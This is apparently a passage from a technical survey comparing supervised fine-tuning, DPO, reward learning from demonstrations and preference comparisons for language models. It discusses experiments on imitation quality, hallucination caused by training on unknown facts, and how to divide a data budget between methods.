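They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment tests imitation of a stronger model and not of people. Another language model judged the results against the original model, and these are the shares of wins, leaving out ties:

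| Training | From the original model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with the model's samples as the rejected answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reward is the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Without SFT, PARED did no better than simply rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness, and worse than copying the demonstrations. After SFT, PARED improved the model further using the same demonstrations, while the simple reward made it worse. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone beat SFT, 64.6 to 57.9 percent. Such a reward therefore currently seems most useful as a second step after SFT or when demonstrations are scarce.

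### Samples that nobody rejected

All these methods lower the reward of answers that the model gives more often than the writers do, however good those answers are. Suppose people always write out a long proof because they don't know a short one, and the model finds the short one 30 percent of the time. These methods would then give the short proof a lower reward, which is the same error as assuming that the person knew route C. SFT would also make the short proof rarer, but it wouldn't produce a reward model that scores short proofs badly and that developers might use to rank other answers.

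Zeng and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the demonstration as the preferred answer if the experts' answers are high-quality. This becomes less safe as the model improves. In Cai and colleagues' DeepMath experiment, the SFT model got 42 percent of the test questions right. If the training questions were similar, about two in five of the answers that DPO first treated as rejected were correct. DPO would make such a correct answer less likely if it was worded differently from the expert's, whereas identical preferred and rejected answers would cancel out. This may be why DPO scored below SFT in mathematics at all three model sizes, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

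RARO can avoid some of this damage by letting its critic declare a tie. But the critic still gets a higher reward for identifying the expert's answer, even when the model's answer is better, and it could do this by recognising the expert's style.

Wiliński and colleagues' results also show that recognising an expert is different from judging quality. Given a random demonstration and a random sample, their classifier scored the demonstration higher 83 percent of the time for adults and 91 percent for children. When they used it to choose the best of 16 answers from a model, its choice beat a random answer in only 54 percent of decided cases for adults, which could be chance, and 63 percent for children. They suggest that the 16 answers may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

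### Facts the model does not know

Applying the identity grounding to text assumes that an answer means the same whether a person or the model writes it. This assumption fails if the person has information the model lacks. For example, a writer asked when a poet was born may know the date and give it, while the model assigns equal probability to four dates. If a correct date scores 1, a wrong one −3 and admitting ignorance 0, the writer scores 1 by giving the date, but the model's expected score from giving one of the four is −2, which is worse than admitting ignorance.

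SFT can't teach the model this difference. If the writers always know the answer, the model learns to respond to questions about birth dates with a date, so it guesses. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem if the reward model has no more information than the language model. The reward model has to score all four dates alike, and it scores them above "I don't know" because the writers never wrote that. The AI researcher John Schulman made the argument about SFT in a 2023 talk.

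Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested it on 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers. They broke the answers into separate claims and asked the base model five questions about each claim that required knowledge. The model could consistently recall 79.4 percent of these claims. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers without the rest, then trained on the result. They also tried two simpler methods from earlier work. Each trained model wrote biographies of 500 people, and the researchers checked the claims against Wikipedia:

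| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Replaced by the base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Without claims the base model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Without claims the base model couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The last row has the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused to write half of the biographies. The rewriting also turned some training answers into refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse from those examples. The third row is clearer evidence for Schulman's argument. There, the model refused no more often and made as many supported claims as before, but about a third fewer unsupported ones. Simply training on the model's own answers didn't help, presumably because they contain its mistakes.

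*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model makes more false statements when its training answers contain more knowledge that is new to it. When asked a question it can't answer, the model imitates the training answers to questions it also couldn't have answered.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a model on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it hadn't, then tested it on other facts it had learned before this training. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it had already learned, accuracy stayed at 96 percent.

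This could still be a general habit of guessing, so Kaplan and colleagues varied the names in the new facts. If the model were only learning to answer regardless of what it knows, the names shouldn't matter. But new facts about invented, realistic names made it forget more and more old facts, while new facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts do harm mainly by interfering with similar facts already stored. A penalty for changing the model's predictions too much reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones.

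The two results are compatible, because Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it could never answer, such as those about many of the people in Becker and colleagues' biographies. Copying can cause both kinds of error, but they need different remedies, because the penalty helps the model retain facts it already knew but doesn't teach it to say when it doesn't know.

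### When the rejected answer was on the screen

A person comparing two answers has seen the one they reject, and they can choose a short proof even if they could never have written it. Zeng and colleagues point out that learning rewards from demonstrations and learning them from preferences coincide when only two answers are possible. Otherwise, learning from a demonstration assumes that the writer chose it over every other possible text, which is a much stronger assumption than that they preferred one of two answers.

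Comparisons can also help with the poet's birth date. Suppose people who check the facts compare the model's guesses with "I don't know". They prefer the guess when it is right, which is one time in four, and "I don't know" otherwise. A reward model that can't tell the dates apart will then score "I don't know" higher than a date by ln 3, or about 1.1, so the language model learns not to guess. This works because the dates come from the model and reflect what it knows. It fails if people don't check, since a confident date may look like the better answer.

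In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fit one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. Zeng and colleagues report that adding demonstrations raised a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.2 to 72.6 percent. Its accuracy on reasoning rose from 69.2 to 76.8 percent, with little change elsewhere. The model trained on both kinds of data had more data, though, so these results don't show which kind is more useful.

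### Spending the same budget on each

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided fixed totals of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference training, mostly DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs across four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. With more examples, it was better to use a larger share for preference training. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

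Using none of the budget for SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered without showing any steps, and DPO penalises large departures from the model it starts with. Using less than 10 percent of the budget for SFT was enough to teach the format and improved results on analytical benchmarks by 15 to 20 percent. Jeon and colleagues also found it best to start with demonstrations, but for a different reason. Here, starting with demonstrations helps because SFT makes the model produce the kind of answer that preference training can then refine.

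These results are based on equal prices for a written answer and a comparison. That is roughly right for human data: Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write an answer and $0.67 to compare two. When GPT-4o produced the data, an answer cost about twice as much as a comparison. Preferences remained the better investment at most of the prices they tried, except when written answers were much cheaper.

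All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the comparisons came from a fixed dataset instead of covering the trained model's latest answers. More importantly for reward learning, the demonstrations were used only for imitation. The experiment shows how to divide a budget between SFT and DPO, but not which kind of data reveals more about what people want. The DPO results in Cai et al. and Wiliński et al. don't settle this either, because the rejected answers were sampled from the model and no person had judged them. No published experiment seems to have compared inverse reinforcement learning on written answers with reward learning from human comparisons at the same budget.
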